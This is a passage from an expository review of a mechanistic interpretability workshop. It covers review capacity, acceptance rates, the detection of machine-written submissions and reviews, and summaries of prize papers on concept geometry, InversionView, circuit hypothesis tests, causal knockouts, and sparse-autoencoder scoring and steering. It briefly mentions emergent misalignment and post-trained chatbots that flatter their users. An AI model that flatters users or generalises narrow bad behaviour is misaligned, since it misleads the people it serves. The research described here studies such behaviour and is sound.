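The NeurIPS 2025 main track would have struggled to meet the same standard. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 20,518 reviewers for 21,575 submissions, so three reviews per paper would have required an average of slightly more than three papers per reviewer.

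The main track, however, had three levels of chairs above the reviewers. Its 1,663 area chairs, senior researchers who weigh the reviews and recommend a decision, handled about 13 papers each, and 199 senior area chairs supervised them. The programme chairs, at the top, reviewed many cases where the scores and the decision disagreed, but did not have time for all of them. They described area chairs who fought for papers that reviewers disliked, and others who found serious faults that reviewers had missed. The conference sometimes rejected high-scoring papers because of such faults.

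Main-track authors can reply to their reviewers, but the 2024 workshop timetable had no stage for replies. The organisers had 25 days after the submission deadline to assign papers, collect reviews and decide. In 2025 they had at most 31 days, because NeurIPS required decisions by 22 September. Their submission deadline was the one NeurIPS recommended to all its workshops. The NeurReps workshop set its deadline a week later, which left 24 days.

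NeurIPS could cancel a workshop whose organisers missed the deadline and then stopped responding. The mechanistic interpretability committee appears to have met the deadline. *Mechinterp Spotlight* (2025), a news item posted on a personal site on 22 September, reports that the workshop had accepted its author's paper with Jeremias Ferrao, Matthijs van der Lende and Clement Neo as a spotlight. The organisers had therefore chosen at least some of the spotlight papers by then.

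In 2026 the workshop had 35 days, and by then it also had area chairs of its own.

The organisers recruited reviewers from within the field by open call. One advantage is that someone who has trained sparse autoencoders is more likely to notice that a paper's baseline is too weak than someone whom a matching system assigned from a neighbouring subject. The NeurIPS programme chairs acknowledged that their own pool of reviewers may lack expertise in newly popular topics, and that even experienced reviewers may struggle while a community of experts is still forming. They had also recruited many first-time area chairs who had volunteered.

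The drawback of specialist reviewers is that they share assumptions. If most of them have published work that assumes features are directions in activations, few will ask whether that assumption holds. The request for people who had written "a mechanistic interpretability paper" also left volunteers to decide whether their work counted. Some NLP researchers who had studied the internals of language models for years might have thought theirs did not.

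### Submissions and acceptance rates

The organisers received 143 submissions in 2024 and accepted 93, or 65 per cent. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) home page gives the number of 2024 submissions as "140+".

Submissions more than doubled each year, to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026, which was 5.6 times the 2024 number. Submissions to the NeurIPS main track grew more slowly, from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, or 2.3 times as many after five years.

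The 2025 home page does not give the number of accepted papers, so the acceptance rate for San Diego is uncertain. At the 2024 rate, the workshop would have accepted about 208 papers. If it had accepted 93 papers, as in 2024, the rate would have been 29 per cent. A number between the two seems likely, but the published rules do not set a number.

In 2026 the main constraint was space. ICML gave the workshop room for about 200 posters in the hall, enough for one submission in four. The organisers did not want to reject papers that the area chairs had found good enough, so they accepted some as virtual posters. The acceptance rate including virtual posters would therefore be higher than 25 per cent.

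| Venue | Submissions | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability workshop, ICML 2024 | 143 | 93 | 65% |
| ICML 2024 main track | 9,653 | 2,609 | 27% |
| Mechanistic interpretability workshop, NeurIPS 2025 | 320 | – | – |
| NeurIPS 2025 main track | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| NeurIPS 2025 position paper track | 496 | 40 | 8% |
| Mechanistic interpretability workshop, ICML 2026 | 801 | – | – |

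The ICML main-track figures come from *ICML 2024 Venue Overview*, a tally by the outside site Paper Copilot. It also gives a total of 2,944 accepted papers, which would make the acceptance rate 30 per cent. But that total adds 2,609 posters, 191 spotlights and 144 oral presentations, and spotlight and oral papers are normally presented as posters too, so the site appears to have counted 335 papers twice.

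The ICML 2024 workshop accepted 93 papers, about 2.4 times the 39 it would have accepted at the conference's main-track rate.

Much of that gap reflects the purpose of a workshop. Organisers want people to come and discuss unfinished work, and authors whose papers are rejected may not come. Neither conference seems to publish acceptance rates for its workshops, so it is hard to tell whether 65 per cent was high for an ICML workshop in 2024. The procedure seems to have been ordinary, since NeurReps and BlackboxNLP also asked for short and long submissions, and BlackboxNLP also used double-blind review for its archival papers.

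Acceptance rates are also a poor measure of how strict reviewers are, because they depend on who submits. A small workshop that attracts mostly experienced researchers can accept two-thirds of its papers and still have a higher standard than one that rejects most of several hundred hurried drafts. If the 2025 or 2026 rate were lower than the 2024 rate, the cause might be weaker submissions or limited poster space.

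The acceptance rates also use different denominators. The 801 papers counted for 2026 include 59 that the organisers rejected without sending them to reviewers. The 8 per cent acceptance rate for position papers excludes such early rejections. NeurIPS (2025) received nearly 700 position papers but counted only the 496 that remained after withdrawals and a first check. The track accepted fewer than 6 per cent of all the papers it received.

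That low rate was partly deliberate. NeurIPS was piloting the track and attributed the rate to its strategy for the pilot and to the nature of position papers. Still, it suggests how hard it was to publish an argument rather than an experiment at a large conference. A researcher who wanted to dispute what "feature" means had a far easier route through a workshop that had asked for such arguments, though a workshop paper counted for less.

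### Where the extra papers came from

Submissions grew partly because more people study the subject. The workshop also became better known after Vienna, and the 2026 organisers opened it to a group of papers that earlier editions had excluded. The share of submissions with a single author rose from about 9 per cent in 2024 (around 13 papers) to 24 per cent in 2026 (roughly 200 papers). Single-author papers account for more than a quarter of the total increase.

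More people also submitted several papers as first author, the position that in machine learning usually goes to whoever did most of the work. In 2024 about 6 per cent of submissions came from someone who was first author of more than one paper in that edition. By 2026 the figure was 19 per cent, and one person was first author of six.

The 2026 programme chairs suspected that AI tools were behind some of this. By then an AI agent could run an experiment on request and write it up as something that looked like a conference paper. The chairs had read hundreds of abstracts and often could not tell what a paper claimed, even after three readings. They are specialists in the subject, so unfamiliar vocabulary is an unlikely explanation.

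Before reviewing began, the organisers ran the abstracts of all 801 submissions through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, and checked every bibliography for references that do not exist. One of the chairs then read each flagged paper. At this stage the organisers rejected only the 59 papers (7 per cent) with incomprehensible abstracts or egregious invented references. The remaining 742 went to reviewers, some of whom complained about the time they spent on careless machine-written work.

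The chairs later used Pangram to measure the full text of submissions from all three editions and found a rising share of machine-written prose. The share was above average in single-author papers and in papers by people who had submitted several. Pangram detects style, so its results don't show whether a model also designed the experiment, or whether someone who writes English as a second language used one to edit sound research.

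### What an acceptance certifies

Acceptance in 2024 meant that reviewers had read a paper's main text, probably within about three weeks, and found it original, technically strong and relevant enough for a specialist audience. They did not have to read the appendix, run the code or repeat experiments, though main-track reviewers seldom repeat experiments either. The main track differs mainly in that authors can reply to reviews, and senior people then look again when reviewers disagree.

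Acceptance is therefore reasonable evidence that a paper addressed a question people in the field cared about and that it had no fault obvious to them, but it is weak evidence that the result is correct. For a claim about a circuit, a later main-track acceptance or a replication by another group should be much stronger evidence.

Rejection was also a weaker sign of low quality than at a main track. The 2024 organisers rejected 50 papers without saying publicly how many they rejected for quality and how many for lack of space. NeurIPS, by contrast, reported that space had a negligible effect on its 2025 main-track decisions, because the chairs accepted comfortably fewer papers than the venue could hold.

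Because accepted papers are non-archival, the version that people cite a year later may differ a good deal from the one the workshop's reviewers saw. In 2024, authors had three weeks between the decision and the 14 July deadline for the final version, and could keep revising after that.

In the conference's programme entry for the Vienna workshop, Barez and colleagues divide the contributed work into oral presentations, spotlights and posters. These grades and the prizes are more informative than acceptance alone, because the organisers awarded them by comparing the accepted papers with one another.

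Almost every review for the 2024 workshop read as human-written. In 2026, Pangram flagged at least one passage as AI-generated in half of the reviews, and flagged 17 per cent of reviews in full. Reviews are short, often with only one or two passages for each question on the form, so the result for any single review is uncertain. But this uncertainty is too small to explain the change over two years.

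AI-generated reviews also affected the scores. The 2026 chairs found that papers Pangram confidently classed as AI-generated received an average recommendation of 3.82 from reviews it classed as AI-generated, against 3.08 from those it classed as human. Because the two kinds of reviewer might have been given different papers, the chairs also looked at 24 papers with at least one review of each kind. On the same paper, the AI-generated review was on average 1.38 points more favourable.

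The sample is only 24 papers, and the chairs excluded all ambiguous cases, which probably include most reviewers who use a model to polish their own notes. The result still suggests that machine-written papers get in more easily when a reviewer has a language model write the review. The rest of the process seems to have caught many of them, since papers that read as heavily AI-generated had a much lower acceptance rate than papers that read as human-written. More than 90 per cent of the spotlight papers had less than a quarter of their text flagged as AI-generated.

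## The five prize papers of ICML 2024

The organisers gave awards to five of the 93 accepted papers. The first prize of $1,000 went to a paper on how language models represent categories such as "animal" and "mammal", the second prize of $500 to a method for reading activations, and the third prize of $250 to a set of statistical tests for circuits. The workshop site listed up to five honourable mentions without cash, and the organisers awarded two, one to a critique of the field's causal experiments and one to a way of scoring sparse autoencoders with board games.

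The organisers do not seem to have published how they picked the winners, some of whom had ties to the workshop. David Bau, who gave the opening talk, co-authored the board-game paper. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who co-authored the third-prize paper, had worked with the organiser Lawrence Chan on an earlier method for testing interpretations. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone recused themselves from the decision.

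At least four of the five papers later passed full conference review. ICLR 2025 accepted the first-prize paper, and the NeurIPS 2024 main track accepted the second-prize, third-prize and board-game papers.

### Categories as vectors

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Its final layer turns the text so far, *x*, into a list of numbers λ(*x*), and the model stores a list of the same length, γ(*y*), for every token *y* in its vocabulary. To score a token, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives their dot product. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next:

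P(*y* | *x*) ∝ exp(λ(*x*) · γ(*y*))

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) asked in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* how these lists represent the fact that a dog is a mammal and a mammal is an animal. Earlier work by three of them had covered only concepts with a natural opposite, which "animal" does not have. For male and female, for example, the step from "man" to "woman" points in much the same direction as the step from "king" to "queen".

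They first "whiten" the token vectors, shifting them so that their average is zero and rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. They change the vectors for texts to match, so the model's predictions stay the same. They write *g*(*y*) for a whitened token vector.

Next they define when a direction represents "is an animal". Adding any positive amount of the direction to the vector for a text must make animal words more likely. It must not affect concepts that are subordinate to "animal", such as mammal versus bird, or that can vary independently of it, such as English versus French.

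Under this definition, every animal word must have the same dot product with the direction. If the direction raised the score of "dog" more than that of "parrot", it would also shift the odds between mammals and birds. Park and colleagues prove that, with a suitable choice of origin, this shared value is some positive number *b* and the value for every other word is zero. They then give the direction the length *b*, so that it becomes a vector they can add to and subtract from others.

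In a made-up three-dimensional example, the vector for "animal" is (2, 0, 0) and the vector for "mammal" is (2, 1, 0).

| Next word | Its vector *g* | Change in score after adding "animal" | Change in score after adding "mammal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 1, −4) | +4 | +5 |
| parrot | (2, −4, 1) | +4 | 0 |
| rose | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Adding "animal" multiplies the odds of "dog" over "rose" by exp(4), or about 55, but leaves the odds between "dog" and "parrot" unchanged. Adding "mammal" raises only "dog". The vector "mammal" minus "animal" is (0, 1, 0), which is orthogonal to "animal" because their dot product is zero.

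The paper's main theorem is that this always happens when such vectors exist. The vector for what distinguishes a mammal from other animals is orthogonal to the vector for animal, and so is the difference between the mammal and bird vectors. A category with several members, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, is represented by a polytope, a shape with one corner for each member.

The theorem describes perfect representations, which training is unlikely to produce, so Park and colleagues checked how close real models come. They used 957 concepts (593 for nouns and 364 for verbs) from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Each concept had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small Google language model. They estimated a vector for each concept from 70 per cent of its words and tested it on the other 30 per cent. On a scale where the theory predicts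 1 for words that belong to the concept and 0 for words that do not, held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the token vectors among the words, the average for held-out words also fell to about 0.

They also added the vectors to the model's final layer. On average, adding the difference between "plant" and "animal" raised the scores of animal words relative to plant words by 5.13 and changed the scores of reptile words relative to mammal words by only −0.06. But the second change had a standard deviation of 1.22, so the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile often rose or fell about threefold.

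### An objection on LessWrong

*The Geometry* soon drew criticism in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on LessWrong, the forum where much of the field had developed. The post reports that the original code gave much the same orthogonality and the same shapes when run on five nonsense categories, each containing around a hundred unrelated objects. The same patterns appeared with random token vectors from an untrained model.

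They blame the whitening step. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal, and the theorem would then hold for any hierarchy. As an example, they imagine a vocabulary of six letters in which a, b and c are "bleggs" and a is a special kind of blegg called a "lant". They define the blegg vector as the sum of the three letter vectors, which makes one of the predicted relations fail. The prize paper's rule for lengths requires the average instead, and with the average every relation holds, even though the categories are meaningless.

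Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening cannot make all its token vectors perpendicular. But random vectors in that many dimensions are already nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they point the same way, and for random pairs in 2,048 dimensions it is typically within about 0.02 of 0.

Park conceded in a reply on LessWrong that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and said that a second version of the preprint had added them. One of the new baselines compares the "child minus parent" difference with a randomly chosen parent. The cosines in that comparison are far from zero, so near-orthogonality is not automatic in this space.

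The other baseline shuffles the token vectors, and here the critics were partly right. Orthogonality survived the shuffling because the words for "mammal" are a subset of the words for "animal", and that overlap alone produces it. Park and colleagues therefore estimated each concept from its own random 70 per cent of words, which breaks the overlap. Orthogonality then held for the real vectors but failed for the shuffled ones, whose cosines were around −0.2, about ten times the typical size for random vectors in this many dimensions.

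Park also disputed a test in which words for joy and sadness had appeared orthogonal, although the emotions are opposites. The critics had plotted the words without estimating a vector for joy. When Park estimated vectors for both emotions from the critics' word lists, the vectors had a cosine of 0.22, so they were neither orthogonal nor opposed.

The workshop version did not rule out a simpler explanation, but the later version gives good evidence that a model's geometry reflects the meanings in WordNet. An objection from LessWrong readers, not the workshop's reviewers, led to the extra experiments.

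Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) published the paper under the same title at ICLR, where they gave it as an oral presentation, a slot that went to the top 1.8 per cent of submissions. Besides the new baselines, the published version adds results on Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, which were largely similar. The abstract of the workshop version mentions only Gemma. The published version also gives less prominence to the claim that natural categories form simplices, the simplest kind of polytope, such as a triangle for three members or a tetrahedron for four. Park and colleagues had presented this as a main result in their Vienna talk, but the published paper leaves the proof to an appendix.

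*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* is one of two 2026 papers that build on the result. It points out that the method handles only concepts whose members are single tokens, so it cannot represent the fact that Babe Ruth was a baseball player. Park and colleagues had noted that whitening works only at the final layer. The newer paper extends the study to intermediate layers and multi-token names.

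*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) revises the explanation. It uses counts of how often words appear near one another in text to predict that the main directions of variation among word vectors will separate a family tree of concepts branch by branch, from the coarsest split to the finest. The paper reports this pattern first in word2vec, an older and much simpler method for learning word vectors, and then in large language models. It calls hierarchical geometry "real and robust" but argues that it need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions. If so, the first-prize paper correctly found a structure but gave too idealised an account of it.

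### Reading an activation through the inputs behind it

The vectors in the first-prize paper require a researcher to name a concept and list its words in advance. *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) presents a method meant to show what an activation contains without this step. The idea is that an activation encodes whatever is common to the inputs that produce it. If a network has nearly the same activation for "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog", but a different one when the subject is Mary, then the activation encodes that the subject is John.

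Different inputs rarely produce exactly the same activation, so they accept any input that comes close. For an activation *z* and a part of the network *f*, they collect the set

{*x* : *D*(*f*(*x*), *z*) ≤ ε}

where *D* measures the distance between two activations and ε is a threshold, which they set at 0.1 in the three main case studies. Nobody can list every possible input, so they train a second network, the decoder, to generate candidates.

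1. They run many inputs through the network under study and record its activations.
2. They train the decoder to reproduce each input from its activation.
3. To interpret one activation, they have the decoder generate many possible inputs, with some added noise for variety.
4. They run these inputs through the original network and measure how close each new activation is to the one they are studying.
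5. They look for what the close inputs have in common and the distant ones lack.

The fourth step checks every match with the original network, which guards against invented inputs. The decoder could still systematically miss some kinds of input, which would make the activation seem to hold more specific information than it does. Huang and colleagues checked for this in one case by enumerating the inputs, and elsewhere by constructing counterexamples to their own interpretations.

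Their simplest test used a transformer with two layers and one attention head, trained to count letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 8, the number of times "v" occurs before the bar. It was correct on 99.53 per cent of new examples. In one example, the model must count "g", which occurs three times. Partway through the first layer, the inputs with the most similar activations all have "g" as the letter to count, but some contain four of them. At the end of that layer, only inputs with three remain within the similarity threshold. In the second layer, the network copies the count to the colon and drops most of the information about the letter, so inputs with three of any letter now produce similar activations. Huang and colleagues confirmed this path by activation patching.

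They then turned to the circuit GPT-2 small uses to choose between two named people. Kevin Wang's team had found 26 attention heads in this circuit and worked out their roles with a series of specially designed experiments. With a decoder of just two layers, InversionView gave a different reading for only three of the heads, all of which had been difficult to interpret with the earlier methods.

The most informative case was a small transformer that added two three-digit numbers with 98.01 per cent accuracy. InversionView showed three heads passing on the hundreds digits and a fourth passing on the tens digits, which the network can use to calculate whether to carry one into the hundreds. Nothing reliably passed on a carry from the ones, which matters in sums like 456 + 345, where that carry causes the tens to carry too. Huang and colleagues found that this missing information accounted for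 all the network's mistakes on the first digit of the answer.

They also found that the network usually represented the two digits in a column separately, although only their sum matters for addition. It stored just the sum when the digits added to 9, the one case where a carry from the right continues to the left. Someone designing a probe would probably not have thought to test for that.

In a preliminary study of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, they read some factual knowledge out of individual attention heads but did not try to explain how the model recalls facts. They acknowledge that the method still takes a lot of human effort when there are many activations to read, and that the decoder needs training on relevant inputs. The distance measure also treats every dimension equally, although the network may not. To reduce the human effort, they gave the generated inputs for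 the addition network to Claude 3, an Anthropic language model, and its descriptions captured the main information in almost every case.

### Whether published circuits pass statistical tests

InversionView helps explain what each part of a circuit does, but researchers must also check that the circuit contains the right parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) introduces statistical tests for this. It treats a language model as a network of attention heads and other components connected by edges, and a circuit as a subset of those edges. According to the circuit hypothesis, small subsets of this kind carry out a model's abilities.

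To run a circuit alone, they replace the activation on every edge outside it with the activation from a run on a corrupted prompt. One of their tasks uses prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", which the model should complete with a number above 73. The corrupted prompt replaces 1973 with 1901, which removes the constraint.

An ideal circuit, on their account, has three properties, and they wrote a strict test for each.

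- *Equivalence:* the circuit should do the task as well as the whole model. On random examples, each should beat the other about half the time, and they allow anything between 40 and 60 per cent.
- *Independence:* once they knock the circuit out, the rest of the model should have no information about the task. Its scores should then be statistically unrelated to those of the whole model.
- *Minimality:* every edge should matter. They add a random path to the circuit, assume that it does nothing, and measure the effect of removing an edge from it. An edge in the original circuit is unnecessary if removing it has no larger effect.

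They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from Tracr, which compiles a program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuits were known. Researchers had found the other four in trained models.

| Circuit | Where it is | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence | Compiled by Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Computing the proportion of a token | Compiled by Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
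| Induction (continuing a repeated pattern) | Small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (predicting a variable name in code documentation) | Small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing between two named people | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (the war example) | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

No discovered circuit passed all three tests, and the two in GPT-2 small passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit and about a fifth of the edges of the names circuit without making either much less faithful to the model. Kevin Wang's team had checked the names circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality, but with a different procedure that involved searching through possible circuits.

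These tests are strict, so Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random ones. The two GPT-2 small circuits matched the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits that contained 90 per cent of the model's edges. The other two beat random circuits with 30 per cent of the edges. So the published circuits capture real structure in the models, even though they are incomplete and larger than necessary. Huang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because a researcher can correctly describe 23 heads in a circuit that also contains unnecessary connections.

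In another comparison, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out only the circuit for both GPT-2 small circuits. This happened when Shi and colleagues substituted activations from the corrupted prompt, but not when they set the activations to zero. They concluded that damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit, since the damage depends partly on quirks in the data.

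They also admit that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. Because a circuit passes these tests when the data show no significant difference, a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. They note too that their experiments kept the settings of earlier studies, and that other settings can change how well a circuit performs. They released their tests as a software package, *circuitry*, built on TransformerLens.

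### Causes that knockouts miss

Shi and colleagues treated the odd knockout result as a measurement problem, but knockouts also have a logical problem. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that most causal work in the field relies on a theory of causation without noticing its known flaws. The theory, which the philosopher David Lewis formalised in 1973, holds that an event depends on a cause if the event would happen with the cause and not without it. Activation patching applies this test directly, usually to one component at a time.

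The theory fails when an effect has several sufficient causes, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose two attention heads each supply the right answer. If a researcher removes only one, the other still supplies it and the output hardly changes, so an experiment that removes one component at a time will miss both heads.

The other flaw is that dependence does not always pass along a chain. Mueller takes an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved.

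If B depends on A and C depends on B, then C is sure to depend on A when A can produce every possible value of B and B lies on every path from A to C. Mueller thinks networks seldom meet these conditions, because many neurons influence each later one and many paths bypass any single component. The full set of activations that one layer passes to the next would meet them, but it is too large and mixed to interpret.

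This matters for finding circuits because many methods keep a component only if changing it changes the final output. Mueller illustrates the problem with a circuit that he and others had published the same year. The circuit continues numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, for example by predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. It included a feature in the fourth layer that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the published circuit fed into this feature, so the circuit didn't show what activated it.

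Mueller reran the same search, this time looking for components that affect this feature rather than the model's final answer. He found a chain that begins with features for particular numbers, continues with features for lists of numbers in any order, and ends with features for increasing sequences. Another chain starts from commas and narrows to commas inside lists of numbers. The new circuit also showed that the feature responds mainly to numbers, not to sequences in general.

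The search also turned up features for citations, probably because many of the example texts contained them. This drawback comes with the approach, since including every local influence would make the circuit too large to understand. Mueller recommends searching with more varied data and testing the resulting explanation on data that differs in controlled ways. He suggests keeping some local influences when the aim is to predict how a model will behave on new inputs. Someone who only wants to edit or shrink a model may need just the components that affect its output.

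Mueller calls the Pythia example an anecdote, and it cannot show how often published circuits leave out important parts, but the logical point does not depend on it. Mueller's paper also complicates Shi and colleagues' results. Their anomaly vanished when they set activations to zero, a method that Mueller says researchers generally consider unprincipled unless zero is a component's normal value.

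### Scoring sparse autoencoders on chess and Othello

People who train sparse autoencoders have similar difficulty judging their results, because nobody has a list of the features that a language model uses. Researchers had mostly relied on indirect scores. They counted how many features were active at once, and measured how much worse the model predicted text when they replaced its activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) chose two models that had learned board games, because they could list what those models knew.

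Other researchers had trained both models from scratch on game transcripts, which record the moves but not the board. The Othello model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and the chess model on 16 million games that people played on the website Lichess. The chess model predicts a legal move 99.8 per cent of the time, and linear probes can read the positions of the pieces from both models' activations. The models must therefore keep track of the board internally, so Karvonen and colleagues could check an autoencoder's features against real positions.

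They listed simple facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 such facts (64 squares times 12 kinds of piece) and Othello has 128. For chess they added strategic facts, such as whether a piece is pinned. They then defined two scores.

*Coverage* measures how well single features match single facts. For each fact, they find the feature that best predicts it and compute that feature's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the feature's activations where the fact is true) and recall (the share of true cases where the feature is active). A feature that is active only when there is a knight on f3, but misses half of those positions, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 score of 0.67. Coverage is the average of these best scores over all facts.

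*Board reconstruction* measures whether the features together contain the whole position. The researchers use 1,000 games to find every feature that predicts some fact about the position with at least 95 per cent precision. In another 1,000 games, they predict that a piece is on a square whenever at least one of the reliable features for that fact is active, then compare the predicted board with the real one.

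| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Best autoencoder on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Autoencoder on an untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The autoencoders find something the models learned, since they do very badly on untrained models. Their high reconstruction scores and middling coverage suggest that they often split a fact about the board among several narrow features. For example, one feature may be active for a knight on f3 in one kind of position, and another for the same knight in a different kind. Together the features recover the board, but few match a fact on their own.

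The probes scored higher than the autoencoders on every measure, and Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders do not capture everything in the models' activations. The comparison favours the probes, because the researchers trained each one to detect a fact they had already chosen and trained the autoencoders without specifying any facts. Even so, a probe is the better tool for someone who knows what to look for.

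They also proposed a new way to train autoencoders, called *p*-annealing. It penalises each entry raised to the power *p*, which reduces the shrinking that the standard penalty causes. Training starts at *p* = 1, which is the standard penalty, and gradually lowers *p* to 0.2. At *p* = 1, the penalty on an entry of 10 is a hundred times that on an entry of 0.1. At *p* = 0.2, it is about 2.5 times as large, so the total penalty comes close to a count of the non-zero entries. They start at *p* = 1 because training that starts at a low *p* tends to get stuck in poor solutions.

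This performed about as well as Gated SAEs, a design from Google DeepMind that needs 50 per cent more computation each time it runs. Autoencoders with 8,192 features looked no better than those with 4,096 on the older measures, but did better on the new ones, coverage and reconstruction, as expected from their size.

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 500 autoencoders for each game, so these comparisons rest on many examples. The main doubt is whether the results apply to language, where nobody can list the facts that a model ought to know. The researchers also chose which facts to count, so a feature for a fact they had not thought of would earn no credit. Neither score measures whether the features are useful for later tasks.

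### New methods and the field's assumptions

Each of the five papers offers a new method or changes an existing one, and most check it where they have an independent answer.

| Award | Paper | Largest model studied | What the authors checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prize | Park and colleagues | LLaMA-3-8B (Gemma-2B in the workshop version) | The WordNet hierarchy |
| Second prize | Huang and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | Activation patching and an earlier circuit |
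| Third prize | Shi and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Two circuits compiled from programs |
| Honourable mention | Mueller | Pythia 70M | An earlier circuit from the same model |
| Honourable mention | Karvonen and colleagues | Two eight-layer game models | Real board positions |

They also address questions from the organisers' call for papers, including whether concepts really are directions, which measures should determine whether an interpretation is valid, and how to improve sparse autoencoders. Several of the answers reflected badly on well-known work. A much-cited circuit failed all three strict tests, and the best autoencoders did worse than probes, an older method. The prizes for these results suggest that the group was not inward-looking.

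All the models were small even for 2024. The organisers had asked for fair comparisons with simpler methods on practical problems, but none of the five papers made one. Karvonen and colleagues came closest, in a setting where the right answers were already known.

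## Prize and spotlight papers at NeurIPS 2025

The organisers published less about the best papers in San Diego than they had about those in Vienna. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's 2025 home page lists keynote speakers and organisers, but no prizes, spotlights or accepted papers. The email that opened the call for papers doesn't mention prizes either, whereas the organisers had offered $1,750 in 2024. The NeurIPS (2025) programme entry for the workshop's second poster session names none of the posters. It is therefore unclear whether the organisers awarded prizes, how many spotlights they chose or how they chose them.

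UniReps (2025), another workshop at the same conference, studies why different networks come to represent things in similar ways. It was more open, publishing the titles and authors of its prize papers and naming its two best reviewers. Two of its honourable mentions went to work close to mechanistic interpretability. One was for a paper on superposition by André Longon, David Klindt and Meenakshi Khosla. The other was for a paper by Eric Zhang, Daniel Aarao Reis Arturi and colleagues on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general.

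Without an official list, the evidence comes from authors. In *Mechinterp Spotlight* (September 2025), Ilija Lichkovski announced a spotlight for a paper with three co-authors but did not give its title. It is almost certainly the paper the same four people released that month. Edward Stevinson of Imperial College London describes three more workshop papers in his post *NeurIPS 2025* (2025) and does not mention a spotlight or prize for any of them.

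### Post-training through a sparse autoencoder

Developers usually train a chatbot to predict text and then adjust it to give answers people prefer. This later stage, called post-training, changes weights throughout the network, so if the model starts to flatter its users, it is hard to find which change caused the flattery.

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, propose a way to see what post-training changes in a model. They keep the model's weights fixed and let post-training adjust only how strongly each feature of a sparse autoencoder is active, so whatever the model learns appears as a set of these adjustments.

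1. They take a chat model and a ready-made sparse autoencoder for one of its layers, and freeze both.
2. They add a small network, the adapter, which reads the activation *x* at that layer and outputs a vector *v* with one entry for each feature.
3. The autoencoder's decoder turns *v* into a correction, which they add to *x* before the rest of the model runs.
4. They train the adapter on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, with a penalty that keeps most entries of *v* at zero.

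The adapter first computes a raw number *u* for each feature and then shrinks it towards zero by a learned threshold τ:

*v* = sign(*u*) · max(|*u*| − τ, 0)

With a threshold of 0.5, a raw value of 2 becomes 1.5 and amplifies the feature, while −2 becomes −1.5 and suppresses it. A raw value of 0.3 becomes 0 and leaves the feature unchanged. Ferrao and colleagues tried an adapter that could only amplify features, but it steered more of them and worked less well. Adding the same fixed correction to every input also did not lower the training loss enough.

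The pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, in a version that a scoring model had rated. For each pair, the adapter tries to reduce a loss called SimPO:

−log σ(β(*L*₁ − *L*₂) − γ)

Here *L*₁ is the average log-probability the model gives each token of the preferred answer, and *L*₂ is the same for the rejected one. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, β sets the scale, and γ is the margin by which the preferred answer should win. A model that exactly meets the margin has a loss of about 0.69, and a model that falls short has a higher loss.

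Ferrao and colleagues call the method Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning, but the name is imprecise. SimPO trains the adapter on a fixed set of rated answers, rather than having it try out answers and collect rewards.

They also show that steering one layer has much in common with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and adds a low-rank matrix to a layer's weights. While a feature is switched on, the adapter adds that feature's direction in an amount that depends linearly on *x*, apart from a constant. This affects the next linear layer's output in the same way as a rank-one change to its weights, so steering 50 features is like a change of rank 50 at most. Other researchers have proved that LoRA can match a target model if the rank is high enough. That result applies only partly to the adapter, which reads a single layer and so responds identically to two earlier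 computations that lead to the same activation.

### How well the steered models performed

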